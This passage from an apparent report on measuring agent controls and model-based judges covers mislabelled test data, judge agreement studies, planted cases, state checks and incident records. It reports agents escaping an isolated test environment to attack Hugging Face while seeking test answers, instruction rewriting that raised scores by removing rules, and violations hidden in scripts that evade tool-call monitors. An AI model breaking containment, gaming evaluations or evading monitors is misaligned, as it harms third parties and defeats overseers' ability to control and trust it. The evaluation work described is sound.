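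In one case, an agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the label was "compliant", so the judge counted the report as a false alarm. Another program, which rewrote the agent's instructions to improve its score, removed the tax rules. The score went up because the agent stopped finding a real violation.

In a test of a control, the same fault would cause a correctly stopped violation to be recorded as a wrongly blocked legitimate action. A team trying to reduce false blocks might then weaken the control where it was working. In Wahi's example, the reviewer's comment contradicted the label, so comparing a sample of labels with the original comments could have exposed the fault. This is a good reason to ask reviewers for a short explanation and to keep it.

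Wahi also found a test case that no honest agent could pass, because the expected answer required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Careful scoring could not fix this mistake, since scorers who followed the answer key would all fail every sound analysis. If one of 20 supposed violations in a test were wrongly labelled in this way, a control that stopped all 19 real violations and correctly allowed the other action would appear to miss 5% of violations.

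Even the description "human-labeled" may need checking. In Wahi's benchmark of code quality, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 software directories. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39. Most of the benchmark therefore measures agreement with a model that imitates the engineers, as Wahi acknowledges. These examples come from one engineer's account of particular production systems, so they show that such faults occur but not how common they are.

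### Why an approval is not a reference label

When an agent pauses to ask "Delete these messages?", the user's answer is both a verdict on the action and the control's decision. An evaluator who used that answer as the reference label would therefore be comparing the control with itself.

The evaluator faces a further complication when asking whether the user authorized the action. Suppose that Emily, who had asked only for suggestions about her email, clicked "approve" without reading which messages the agent wanted to delete. If her click counts as authorization, an approval step can never let through an unauthorized action, no matter how carelessly people click. To test the step, the evaluator has to compare the deletion with what Emily had asked for before the prompt appeared. This problem doesn't arise when the evaluator is checking whether an action followed company policy, because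 a customer can't authorize a cancellation that an airline forbids.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, every participant's session contained the same 18 actions. The researchers had classified 11 in advance as required by the task and seven as overreach, so they could score a participant's approval of an overreaching action as an error.

After the task, participants reviewed the actions the agent had executed and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". This review is closer to adjudication because it is separate from the decision to let the action proceed. However, the list left out actions that weren't executed, so the review couldn't show whether the control had blocked something the user wanted. "Fine with it" also doesn't mean the user authorized the action, since Emily might not mind losing her promotional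 emails even if she hadn't authorized it.

The user knows what the request was supposed to mean, which an outside reviewer doesn't. But a user's account can shift, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* lists subjective and changing standards of correctness among the difficulties of checking an agent's work. A reviewer should therefore start from the request as the user wrote it, and ask the user what it meant only where the wording leaves that open. The reviewer should ask before telling the user what the agent did, so that the outcome doesn't influence the answer.

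## When can model-based judges be trusted?

Wang and colleagues' annotators needed five to 20 hours to label a single computer task, so few organizations could have people review every run that carefully. A model-based judge can review thousands of runs without fatigue, but it can also repeat the same mistake in every run of a certain kind. Im's judge, for example, passed every forbidden database change that annotators had confirmed.

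### From the record to a verdict

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to look for misbehaviour by coding agents, and published the judge's instructions. To check for tampering with the agent's working environment, the judge received the user's task and the full log of the run. A short rubric defined a violation as a change to the environment that the task neither required nor authorized, with examples such as installing packages or restarting services. The judge returned a flag (1 for a violation, 0 for none), a list of the violations and an explanation citing specific actions in the log.

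A judge of the forbidden airline cancellation would need the same three parts: a record that includes the fare class and the time of booking, a rubric that includes the fare rule, and a verdict on whether the airline allowed the cancellation, not on whether the agent had helped the customer. An explanation makes the verdict easier to check because a reviewer can look up the actions it mentions, but a judge can also write a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict.

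The rubric also has to settle questions that the policy leaves open. Firms format spreadsheets differently, so Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, gave every agent a written set of house standards. The judge could then check each workbook against those standards instead of deciding whether an unusual convention was acceptable. An airline could likewise state in advance whether a mistake that the agent corrects still counts as a violation. Im's annotators had to settle that question between their two attempts at labelling.

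You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe the basic arrangement as a function of two inputs:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is what is being judged, such as a run, and C is everything else the judge receives, such as the policy. If the agent cancelled the booking without looking up the fare class, and nobody added the fare class to C, the judge doesn't have enough information to determine whether the rule applied.

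An agentic judge can look for the missing evidence. It starts with the same material, runs a check with a tool, notes the result and repeats this until it is ready to give a verdict. For the cancelled booking, it might query the database for the fare class and then confirm that the refund went through. Some agentic judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on the last result. You et al. do not count a system as agentic just because several models vote, since voting alone adds no evidence. They compared published scores and found that agentic judges improved on ordinary ones, but unevenly.

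Giving a judge tools, such as database queries, creates new problems. If an agent cancels a booking, for example, the booking may change again before the judge queries it, so the judge needs the state of the database at the time of the cancellation. A judge that chooses its own checks may also leave much of a run unexamined.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model-based judge may have missed a difference between two agents. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, agents ran experiments and wrote research papers, and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper against the agent's files. The judge gave similar integrity scores, about 92 or 93 out of 100, to agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But a fixed program that traced numbers in the papers to result files confirmed 63% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's numbers and only 14% of the Claude Opus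 5.5 agent's. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper covered the tracing of numbers, and it may have checked little beyond the headline results. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, because their program also fails to confirm many numbers that have a proper source.

### How well did judges match experts?

Poeltl and colleagues tested an agentic judge on constructed examples and real work. In their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, agents build financial workbooks, and the judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) grades each one on up to 109 criteria. One criterion is that formulas must not contain numbers typed in directly.

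For each criterion, the researchers made two versions of a correct workbook, one that clearly satisfied the criterion and one altered to violate it. They ran the judge three times on each of the resulting 218 examples. Experts then graded 12 workbooks produced by agents, with the correct solution for reference, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with the judge's.

| | Constructed examples | Agents' workbooks |
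|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violations missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Satisfied criteria wrongly flagged | 0.31% | 1.82% |

Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on real work, but the share of missed violations more than tripled. Agents' own mistakes are often ambiguous, unlike the constructed violations, which were designed to be clear. Accuracy fell so little because the agents' workbooks violated only about 19% of the criteria, according to the published rates. The 11.1% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from 12 workbooks and an agent may repeat the same fault throughout a workbook.

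Taking the majority of three verdicts on each constructed example would have corrected most of the judge's errors. The judge gave 12 wrong verdicts, spread over 11 of the 218 examples. It was wrong twice on only one example, so the majority verdict would have been right on the other 217.

A low error rate on individual criteria can still produce a high error rate on whole workbooks. If all 109 criteria apply and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that a perfect workbook receives no false flag is (1 − 0.0182)^109, or about 13%. Poeltl and colleagues therefore let a workbook pass with up to eight recorded violations, depending on their importance. They calculate that a perfect workbook then passes about 95% of the time, but some workbooks with real violations pass too. An airline couldn't use this solution, because a single forbidden cancellation makes a run a violation.

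*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-based judges with people at scoring harmful content. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored the reasoning and answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 on each of 20 principles. Three people scored 80 samples on the same principles. The judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. This held for exact scores, correlations and a simple split into safe and unsafe.

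This is encouraging for judgments about text, but it is weaker evidence about controls on agents. The judges didn't have to work out whether a tool call was authorized or what it had changed. Nearly all the content in the full benchmark was harmless, with average scores between about 1.01 and 1.09. If the 80 samples were similar, a judge that always answered "1" would have matched most of the scores exactly. Agreeing with people as much as they agree with each other is also a low standard when people disagree a lot, as Im's annotators did about policy compliance.

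### Consistent judges that disagree with each other

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, showed how much a score can depend on the judge. Their benchmark tests agents on financial tasks. They took one set of answers, all from GPT-5.2, and had three models score it:

| Judge | Knowledge retrieval | Analytical reasoning | Options trading | Crypto trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
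| GPT-5.2 | 50.6 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 47.4 |

GPT-5.2's overall score ranged from 55.2 to 66.5, depending on the judge. If the other 11 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard had kept their scores, the highest score would have put GPT-5.2 first and the lowest would have put it third, less than a point ahead of the next agent. The scores differed most in knowledge retrieval, which had only 18 tasks. The researchers compared the judges with one another rather than with experts, so the results don't show which judge was most accurate.

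The crypto scores hardly varied because a formula, rather than a model, calculates them from the returns and risks of simulated trades. But that stability doesn't make them a good measure of how agents cope with manipulated market data, which the section was meant to test. Seven of the 12 agents scored about 33 whether or not the data had been manipulated. Yuan and colleagues think these agents were following a fixed strategy, such as hardly trading. Similar scores therefore don't show that an agent recognised the manipulation.

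Alfaqeeh and colleagues also measured whether each judge gave the same verdicts when it graded a paper again. GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* four times, and all four verdicts matched on 90.0% of the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 then graded 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubric. On the few papers it graded more than once, its verdicts matched on 98% to 100% of the criteria.

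The two judges agreed on only 82.3% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. On the criteria for research integrity, kappa was 0.38. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers for integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed six. Running either judge again would not have revealed this difference, because each applied its own standard consistently. A majority vote can remove random errors of the kind Poeltl and colleagues found in their constructed examples, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

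Nobody has settled which judge was right on the 438 verdicts where the two differed. The judges also ran in different software and had different access to files, so the difference between the models may not explain the whole gap.

Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order. Poeltl and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with a stronger judge, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which scored workbooks 1.91 points lower on average but also kept the three agents it graded in the same order. Changing the judge may therefore affect some comparisons less than it affects absolute rates, although the judges that Lù and colleagues tested on web tasks reversed the order of two agents. A control's miss rate is an absolute rate, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the miss rate is right.

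### Rare violations and long records

To check their judges, Do and colleagues had three people label 200 coding runs on four questions and took the majority answer as correct. The table gives each judge's agreement with that answer, with kappa in brackets.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent fail to read the required files, or read others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
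| Did it fail to follow the instructions? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Did it change its environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed least on whether the agent had followed its instructions. Do and colleagues explain that the judge must track every action in a long log and decide whether the combined result meets the requirements. Someone judging whether an agent stayed within its authorization often has to do the same. When the researchers read the judges' explanations, they also found that disagreements clustered in runs with exceptionally long logs. They suspect that judges lose track of what has accumulated, but long runs may be harder to judge for other reasons.

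The third row looks much better only if one ignores the kappas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the annotators disagreed about only four of the 200 runs, but they can't have flagged any of the same runs, because even one shared flag would have put kappa well above zero. Taken together, the published figures for all three judges are possible only if the annotators found a single environment violation and every judge missed it. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 14 other runs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 51.

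Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations, and kappa does vary widely when there are so few. But the high agreement is uninformative for the same reason. The annotators found a violation in only one of the 200 runs, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on the other 199. One violation is also far too few to estimate how often a judge misses them.

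The researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash as their main judge, and it flagged environment violations in as many as 53% of runs for one combination of agent, model and task type. The annotators confirmed none of its 14 flags in the sample, so many of the violations it reported in the rest of the benchmark could be false alarms.

Differences between the annotators' instructions and the judge's may explain some of these errors. For wasted resources, annotators had to label ambiguous cases as no violation, but the judge's instructions contained no such rule. For changes to the environment, the annotators had more detail on which file edits to ignore. An organization should check that its judge and its reviewers have been given the same criteria before it attributes errors to the model.

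### Shared errors and self-preference

An agent may cancel a non-refundable booking because it misreads an exception in the fare rules. A judge that uses the same model may misread the exception in the same way and pass the run. If the control on the cancellation tool also uses that model, it can let the violation through and the judge can then fail to count it, which makes the measured miss rate too low. In Im's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini served as one of the agents, as the verifier inside the control and as the main judge. The experiment wasn't designed to show how many errors the three shared, but an organization could easily build the same arrangement without noticing the risk.

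Models from different vendors can agree on a wrong verdict too, for instance if they learned from similar text or if the record misleads them in the same way. Judges from three companies all missed the only environment violation in Do and colleagues' sample, though one case can't show how common such shared errors are.

Adding a different kind of adjudicator may help more. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 numbers from the research papers, along with possible sources from the agent's files, and asked whether each number had a proper source. They compared its answers with those of their fixed program, which checks whether the words around a number match the labels in the result file. Among 129 numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method, people found 35 without a proper source. The model wrongly accepted 11 of these and the program six, but they had only one mistake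 in common.

If the model and the program had made their mistakes independently, they would have shared about two, so there is no sign that they had the same weaknesses, although the sample is too small to rule out some overlap in their errors. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were sound. However, the program confirmed only about half of the properly sourced numbers, which leaves many for a person to check.

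Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Song (2026), who found that a judge using a different model from the agent can catch errors that a judge using the same model misses. But Song also found that a judge's ability matters as much as its independence, so a weak judge from another vendor may be a poor choice.

A separate problem is self-preference, where a judge favours text that it or a related model wrote. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that language models can recognise their own output and prefer it. Two recent tests on agents' work gave less clear results.

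Poeltl and colleagues compared an agent based on Fable 5.1 with one based on GPT-6 Astra. The Fable agent trailed by 11.28 points when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and by 11.58 points when Fable 5.1 was the judge, a difference well within the margin of error. If the judges had favoured agents from their own company, the gap should have been smaller with Fable 5.1 as the judge. The judges applied narrow criteria, such as whether numbers were right-aligned, which probably left little room for preference.

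The second comparison is suggestive but weak. In the study of research papers, Anthropic's judge was more lenient than OpenAI's towards every group of agents, but especially towards Anthropic's own. The share of criteria it marked as failed was lower than OpenAI's judge's by 8.6 percentage points for Anthropic's agents, 3.8 points for open-weight agents and 2.2 points for OpenAI's agents. With only 30 papers, these differences between groups could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's judge had also failed OpenAI's agents on just 3.5% of criteria, so Anthropic's judge had little room to be more lenient towards them. Even if the differences between groups are real, they don't show whether Anthropic's judge favoured Anthropic's agents or OpenAI's judge was too hard on them.

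Text written by the agent can also influence a judge, because the judge reads it as part of the record.

### Validating a judge

Before using a judge's verdicts as reference labels, an organization should test the judge on carefully labeled runs that contain the kind of violation the control is meant to stop. The test of numbers in research papers shows why testing on a related kind of violation isn't enough. Among all the numbers that people had labeled, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all six that had no source in the agent's files, but accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. If the validation set had contained only invented numbers, the test would have found no errors.

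An airline that wants to use a model-based judge to count forbidden cancellations should test the judge on examples of them, including ones where the agent is polite and the fare rule has an exception. The judge's accuracy on requests for dangerous information would be weak evidence of its accuracy on this task.

The labeled runs should also be as long as those the judge will read in use, and the judge should receive them in the same form. If it normally receives a shortened log, the validation must use the shortened log too, while the people labeling the runs work from the full record. Reporting errors separately for the longest runs also helps, since a good average over many short runs could hide poor results on long ones.

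The organization needs to know both of the judge's error rates, because even a low rate of false flags matters when violations are rare. At the error rates Poeltl and colleagues measured on real workbooks, about half of the flags a judge raised on the airline's 1,000 attempted cancellations would be wrong.

A random sample may contain too few violations to show how often the judge misses them, as happened with the 200 coding runs. The organization can add violations to the sample, as long as it calculates the two error rates separately. Overall accuracy on that sample would not apply to ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer violations.

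A team should finish adjusting a judge before the final test, and should use different runs for the two. If the team keeps rewriting the judge's instructions until the verdicts match a set of labels, the judge's score on those labels will overstate how well it does on new runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, for example, fixed their program's main settings before anyone labeled a number, and later tested it on papers they had not used during development.

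A judge has to be validated again whenever its model or instructions change. A better model can apply a stricter standard, as Fable 5.1 did with the workbooks. New instructions can matter even more. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol marked far more of the correct runs as failures once it also received the company's policy. An organization that changed its judge between two tests of a control could mistake the judge's new standard for a change in the control.

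Validation is also worth repeating when the agent changes, because a new agent may make different mistakes. When Poeltl and colleagues examined workbooks with wrong final figures, they traced 85% of the strongest agents' failures to misread instructions or poor professional judgment, compared with 52% for the weaker agents. Most of the weaker agents' other failures were more basic, such as blank answer cells or broken formulas. Validating a judge only on the weaker agents would therefore test it on a smaller share of misreadings and poor judgment than it would meet with the strongest agents.

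## What can planted test cases and checks on system state settle?

To validate a judge, an evaluator needs runs whose correct verdict is already known. Planted cases provide these runs because the tester chooses in advance whether each one contains a violation. A state check can work without a judge because a program compares recorded database changes, permissions or network connections with a fixed rule. In both methods, people decide what counts as a violation before the run instead of after it, so a mistake in the case or the rule can affect every verdict based on it.

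### A planted case, from specification to verdict

Suppose the airline's policy forbids cancelling a basic fare more than 24 hours after booking. A tester creates a basic-fare booking dated three days ago, checks that no exception applies, and writes a customer message asking to cancel it. If the agent cancels the booking, it has violated the policy, so nobody has to read the conversation to determine whether a violation occurred.

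If the agent refuses the request, the control never receives a cancellation to check. To test the control anyway, the tester can send it the cancellation call directly, along with the conversation that led to the call. If the control lets the call through, the tester records a miss.

A control that blocked everything would pass this test. The tester therefore also needs a legitimate request that the control should allow, with the same message and fare but a booking made this morning. *Tau-bench*, the predecessor of tau2-bench, had too few tasks that required the agent to act. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that did nothing passed 38% of its airline tasks, because the correct outcome of those tasks was an unchanged database.

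### How known labels restrict a judge

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses planted cases to test a control of the same name that works inside the operating system. The control can warn an agent, block an action or stop a program when a command, file change or network connection breaks a project's rules. For each of 38 rules, the researchers had a coding agent write five traces (recorded sequences of actions). Two complied with the rule but came close to breaking it. The other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a file that looked harmless to run.

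The tested agent continued from each trace for up to five more steps, and a model-based judge then decided how the control had performed. The judge received the planted label, which limited its possible verdicts:

| Planted label | Verdicts the judge could return |
|---|---|
| Violation | True positive, false negative or unclear |
| Compliant | True negative, false positive or unclear |

The judge could not excuse a missed violation by deciding that the action was acceptable. It could answer "unclear" if the planted label seemed invalid or the evidence was insufficient, but it gave a definite verdict on all 190 traces in the main results.

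The judge still had to decide whether the control had handled the violation, and the definition it used makes the results easy to misread. Zheng and colleagues compared the full version of ActPlane, which explains to the agent what it did wrong, with a version that gives no explanation. The false-negative breakdown below follows from their published detection rates.

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
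|---|---|---|
| Violations judged true positives (of 114) | 86 | 27 |
| Violations judged false negatives (of 114) | 28 | 87 |
| False negatives that ActPlane had detected | 2 | 59 |
| Compliant traces judged false positives (of 76) | 18 | 1 |

ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations both with and without the explanation. Removing the explanation raised the false-negative rate from 25% to 76%, mostly because ActPlane detected violations without getting the agent to change course, so false negatives shouldn't be treated as misses. Detection doesn't guarantee prevention either, since some rules only issue a warning. To calculate a miss rate, an evaluator would need to record separately whether the forbidden action took effect.

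Zheng and colleagues reviewed the verdicts that the judge had marked for a second look, plus 50 random ones, and agreed with all of them. This is reassuring, but a random sample of 50 with no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

The choice of test cases also affected how the controls compared. Three other controls, which examined only the agent's tool calls, did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the violations hidden in harmless-looking files. A test containing only direct violations would have made all four controls look similar.

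### Results may not transfer to other cases

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on 60 curated tool calls and on cases from AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions, known as injections, in material the agent reads.

| | Curated tool calls | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 calls, some violating and some compliant | 35 injected instructions and 97 user requests |
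| Violations missed | 15% | 46% |
| Legitimate cases wrongly blocked | 9% | 10% |

The miss rate tripled while the false-block rate hardly changed. Ray attributes this to Llama-Guard being built to recognise harmful content, which overlaps only partly with violations of an agent's policy.

The AgentDojo cases also differed from the curated calls in that they were bare instructions, without the conversation or tool results an agent would have seen. Ray labeled an instruction as a violation because it came from an attacker, even if nothing in the wording revealed this. A panel of models agreed with one another more than with these labels, so some of the missed injections may have been impossible to recognise from the text provided. The 46% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 35 injections, and the true rate for similar instructions could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 62%.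 Even so, a company that had tested Llama-Guard only on the curated calls would have had no warning that the model's miss rate could be much higher elsewhere.

Planted violations can also be easier to spot than real ones. Poeltl and colleagues found that their judge missed a larger share of faults in agents' own workbooks than in altered ones. An airline could reduce this problem by basing its planted cases on violations from past runs, but it would then test only for kinds of violation it had already found.

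Controls, like judges, need to be tested on new cases after they are adjusted. Zheng and colleagues showed a model the 28 traces on which ActPlane had failed and let it revise the rules. The new rules succeeded on 26 of the 28 traces, but since the model had already seen them, the result shows only that the rules can be repaired.

Testing individual calls can't show what an agent does after a control blocks one, so measuring the control's effect on whole runs requires letting the agent continue. Ray ran the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without a small model as the control. In 34 of them, the attack succeeded only without the control. In five, it succeeded only with the control, because blocking one action had changed what the agent did next.

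### A state check, from specification to verdict

Many software projects tell coding agents to run the tests before committing a change (saving it to the project's history). To turn this instruction into a state check, someone has to specify which tests to run, what counts as passing and what happens if the agent edits the code again afterwards. Zheng and colleagues' precise version for one project allows a commit only if the command `go test` has finished successfully since the last change to a source file.

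Suppose the system recorded these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The agent edits a source file |
| 10:05 | `go test` finishes successfully |
| 10:07 | A script started by the agent edits the file again |
| 10:09 | The agent commits the change |

The commit is a violation because the last edit came after the last successful test. A program can detect this by comparing the times, without a model or a reviewer.

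The verdict depends on a complete log of file changes, commands and their results, including those of any script the agent started. If the 10:07 edit were missing, the check would clear the commit. If the log of a compliant run lacked the successful test, the check would report a violation that never happened. A list of the agent's tool calls isn't enough, because it might show that the agent ran a script but not what the script changed.

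A separate process should also start recording before the agent starts work, and store the log where the agent can't change it. Otherwise the agent could delete the record of an edit or add a test that never ran. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that similarly collects a trace of the run, logs from the services the agent uses and a snapshot of the final environment, all outside the agent's view. It then compares the tool calls and service logs with 125 rules about forbidden actions. An ordinary model-based judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the full method found. This figure doesn't include violations that both missed.

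The airline's essential log is the booking system's own history of changes, since a tool's reply can be misleading. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that had to turn off a user's automatic email replies. The agent chose the right account, the update returned no error, and the agent reported success. But it had stored text where the system expected a true-or-false value, and the system treated any text as "on". Only a check of the stored value and its type revealed the mistake.

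The log should also be independent of the control. If a control examines only tool calls and the state check reads only the log of those calls, both will miss a commit hidden in a script, and the measured miss rate will be too low. In their second experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran ActPlane on the 361 tasks of *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a benchmark whose own scripts inspect the final files, databases and websites. Without ActPlane, the agent produced an unsafe outcome in 106 tasks, and ActPlane failed to stop 28 of these. Some of the 28 involved uploads or database changes inside a service, which ActPlane's monitoring of the operating system did not cover. A state check using ActPlane's own records would also have missed these uploads and changes.

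Even a complete log may support only a limited conclusion. ActPlane can mark a program that has read a file of passwords and flag it if it later connects to an outside address. The flag shows that the passwords could have left the computer, but the program may have sent something else.

### When the fixed answer is wrong

Automatic tests of code are also fixed checks, and OpenAI has audited two widely used collections of them. The tests measure whether an agent can write software, not whether it obeys a policy, but they show how automatic scoring can go wrong even after careful preparation.

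SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. An agent receives a description of each problem, and its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts screened each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these problems, and another team checked any fault they reported.

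The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

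The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample consisted of problems that a model often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions make problems harder to solve, so they are overrepresented in such a sample. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall share would be about 16%. The sample was also unlikely to include tests that accept wrong solutions, because a model would tend to pass those consistently. Similarly, an airline that audited its state check only on runs the check had failed would miss the runs it had wrongly passed.

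OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
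|---|---|---|
| AI agents investigated and a researcher decided | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers reviewed each task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review covered them, so any faults the filter missed would raise the total. The engineers judged each task before reading the filter's analysis, which reduced the risk that they would defer to it.

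The two reviews differed most over tests that were too lenient. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and researcher put it at 4.1%. Leading models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks were broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so the faults did not always lower their scores.

Similar mistakes occur in checks on data and tools. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes a task that asked for a country's growth "rate". An agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba, but the check expected the same figure as a percentage, 4.41, and marked it wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four benchmarks of tool use. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). This isn't an error rate for fixed checks alone, because some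 of the benchmarks use model-based judges. The researchers offer their own benchmark as an alternative, which gives them a reason to emphasise the faults of existing ones.

An airline can look for such faults by having people review a random sample of both passed and failed runs without seeing the check's verdict. If the check is wrong, the airline should correct it and rescore all earlier runs.

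### Blocked attempts, intent and authorization

A check of only the final database can't count the violations a control stopped. If the control blocks a forbidden cancellation, the booking remains unchanged, just as it would if the agent had never tried to cancel it. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violating actions that the agent carried out, which is suitable for measuring how much harm got through. To calculate a miss rate, an evaluator also needs a log of the agent's proposed actions that the control blocked, and a verdict on each one.

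The scripts in *OpenAgentSafety* can detect that an agent deleted a protected file, but not that it tried to delete one and failed. The benchmark therefore uses a model-based judge to look for unsafe intent in the agent's reasoning and actions. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) excludes risky intent that had no effect on the environment, so the two benchmarks could classify the same failed attempt differently. Even when an action succeeds, a state check can't distinguish a deliberate violation from a mistake.

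Authorization is difficult for a different reason, which is that it can depend on where an instruction came from. Ray demonstrated this with 123 pairs of cases that had the same tool call and the same instruction. The call was authorized in one case because the instruction came from the user, and unauthorized in the other because it came from untrusted tool output. A check that examined only the call could do no better than guess. When two small models also received the source of the instruction, one rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 116 pairs, but the other did so in only 15 and gave equal ratings in the remaining 108.

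A state check can test whether an action was authorized only if the system records who authorized what and a written rule defines what counts as authorization. For example, if approvals were logged, a check could test whether an agent broke a rule against updating software packages without approval. But if a user asks an agent to "tidy up" her email, no log can show whether she meant it to delete old messages. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* uses fixed checks for conditions that can be verified directly and a model-based judge where the request has to be interpreted.

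Planted cases can't show how often violations occur in real use, because the tester decides how many to include. The 60% share of violations in Zheng and colleagues' traces is therefore not an estimate of how often coding agents break rules. A state check on every live run can count violations of the rule it tests if the log is complete, but it can't count violations of rules that nobody has turned into checks. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 policies in the instruction files of 64 software projects. They found that 45% could be enforced by monitoring commands, file access and network connections, and another 38% required inspecting file contents. The other 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or communication, which left no system event to check.

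## What can incident reports and other later outcomes settle?

Unlike planted cases and state checks, outcome records can reveal violations that nobody anticipated. But a record exists only if somebody notices the harm, and it helps evaluate a control only if somebody connects the harm to the agent.

### What each record confirms

The airline might learn about a forbidden cancellation in several ways:

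| Record | What it confirms | Who has to notice | When it might appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Somebody undid the action | A customer or employee who looks at the booking again | When someone next opens the booking |
| Complaint | A customer objected to the result | The customer | Within minutes, or on the day of travel |
| Loss | The airline paid out money it should have kept | Whoever reconciles the accounts | At the next reconciliation |
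| Notice from an affected third party | The agent's actions reached another organization's system | The third party, which must also identify the source | Days or months later, if ever |
| Incident report | Investigators reached a conclusion about what happened | Someone who raises the alarm, and someone who grasps its importance | After the investigation |

A reversal or complaint doesn't establish a violation. A customer may reinstate a booking because their plans changed, even though the airline's policy allowed the cancellation. Complaints can also be misleading. A customer who received a refund that the fare rules forbid has no reason to complain, while a customer whom the agent correctly refused may be angry. If the airline used complaints as reference labels, it would count the forbidden refund as correct and the correct refusal as an error.

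Even solid evidence of harm may not identify the cause. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and could reconstruct the attack, but it didn't know which model the agent system used.

OpenAI had the missing evidence. Its agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they broke out and attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's responders later found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion, which helped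 connect the two investigations.

### How incidents came to light in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was one of several cases in which developers' agents got into other organizations' systems. For each case, the table lists when it happened, when the developer identified it and when the public learned of it.

| Case | Occurred | Developer identified it | Made public | How the developer found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
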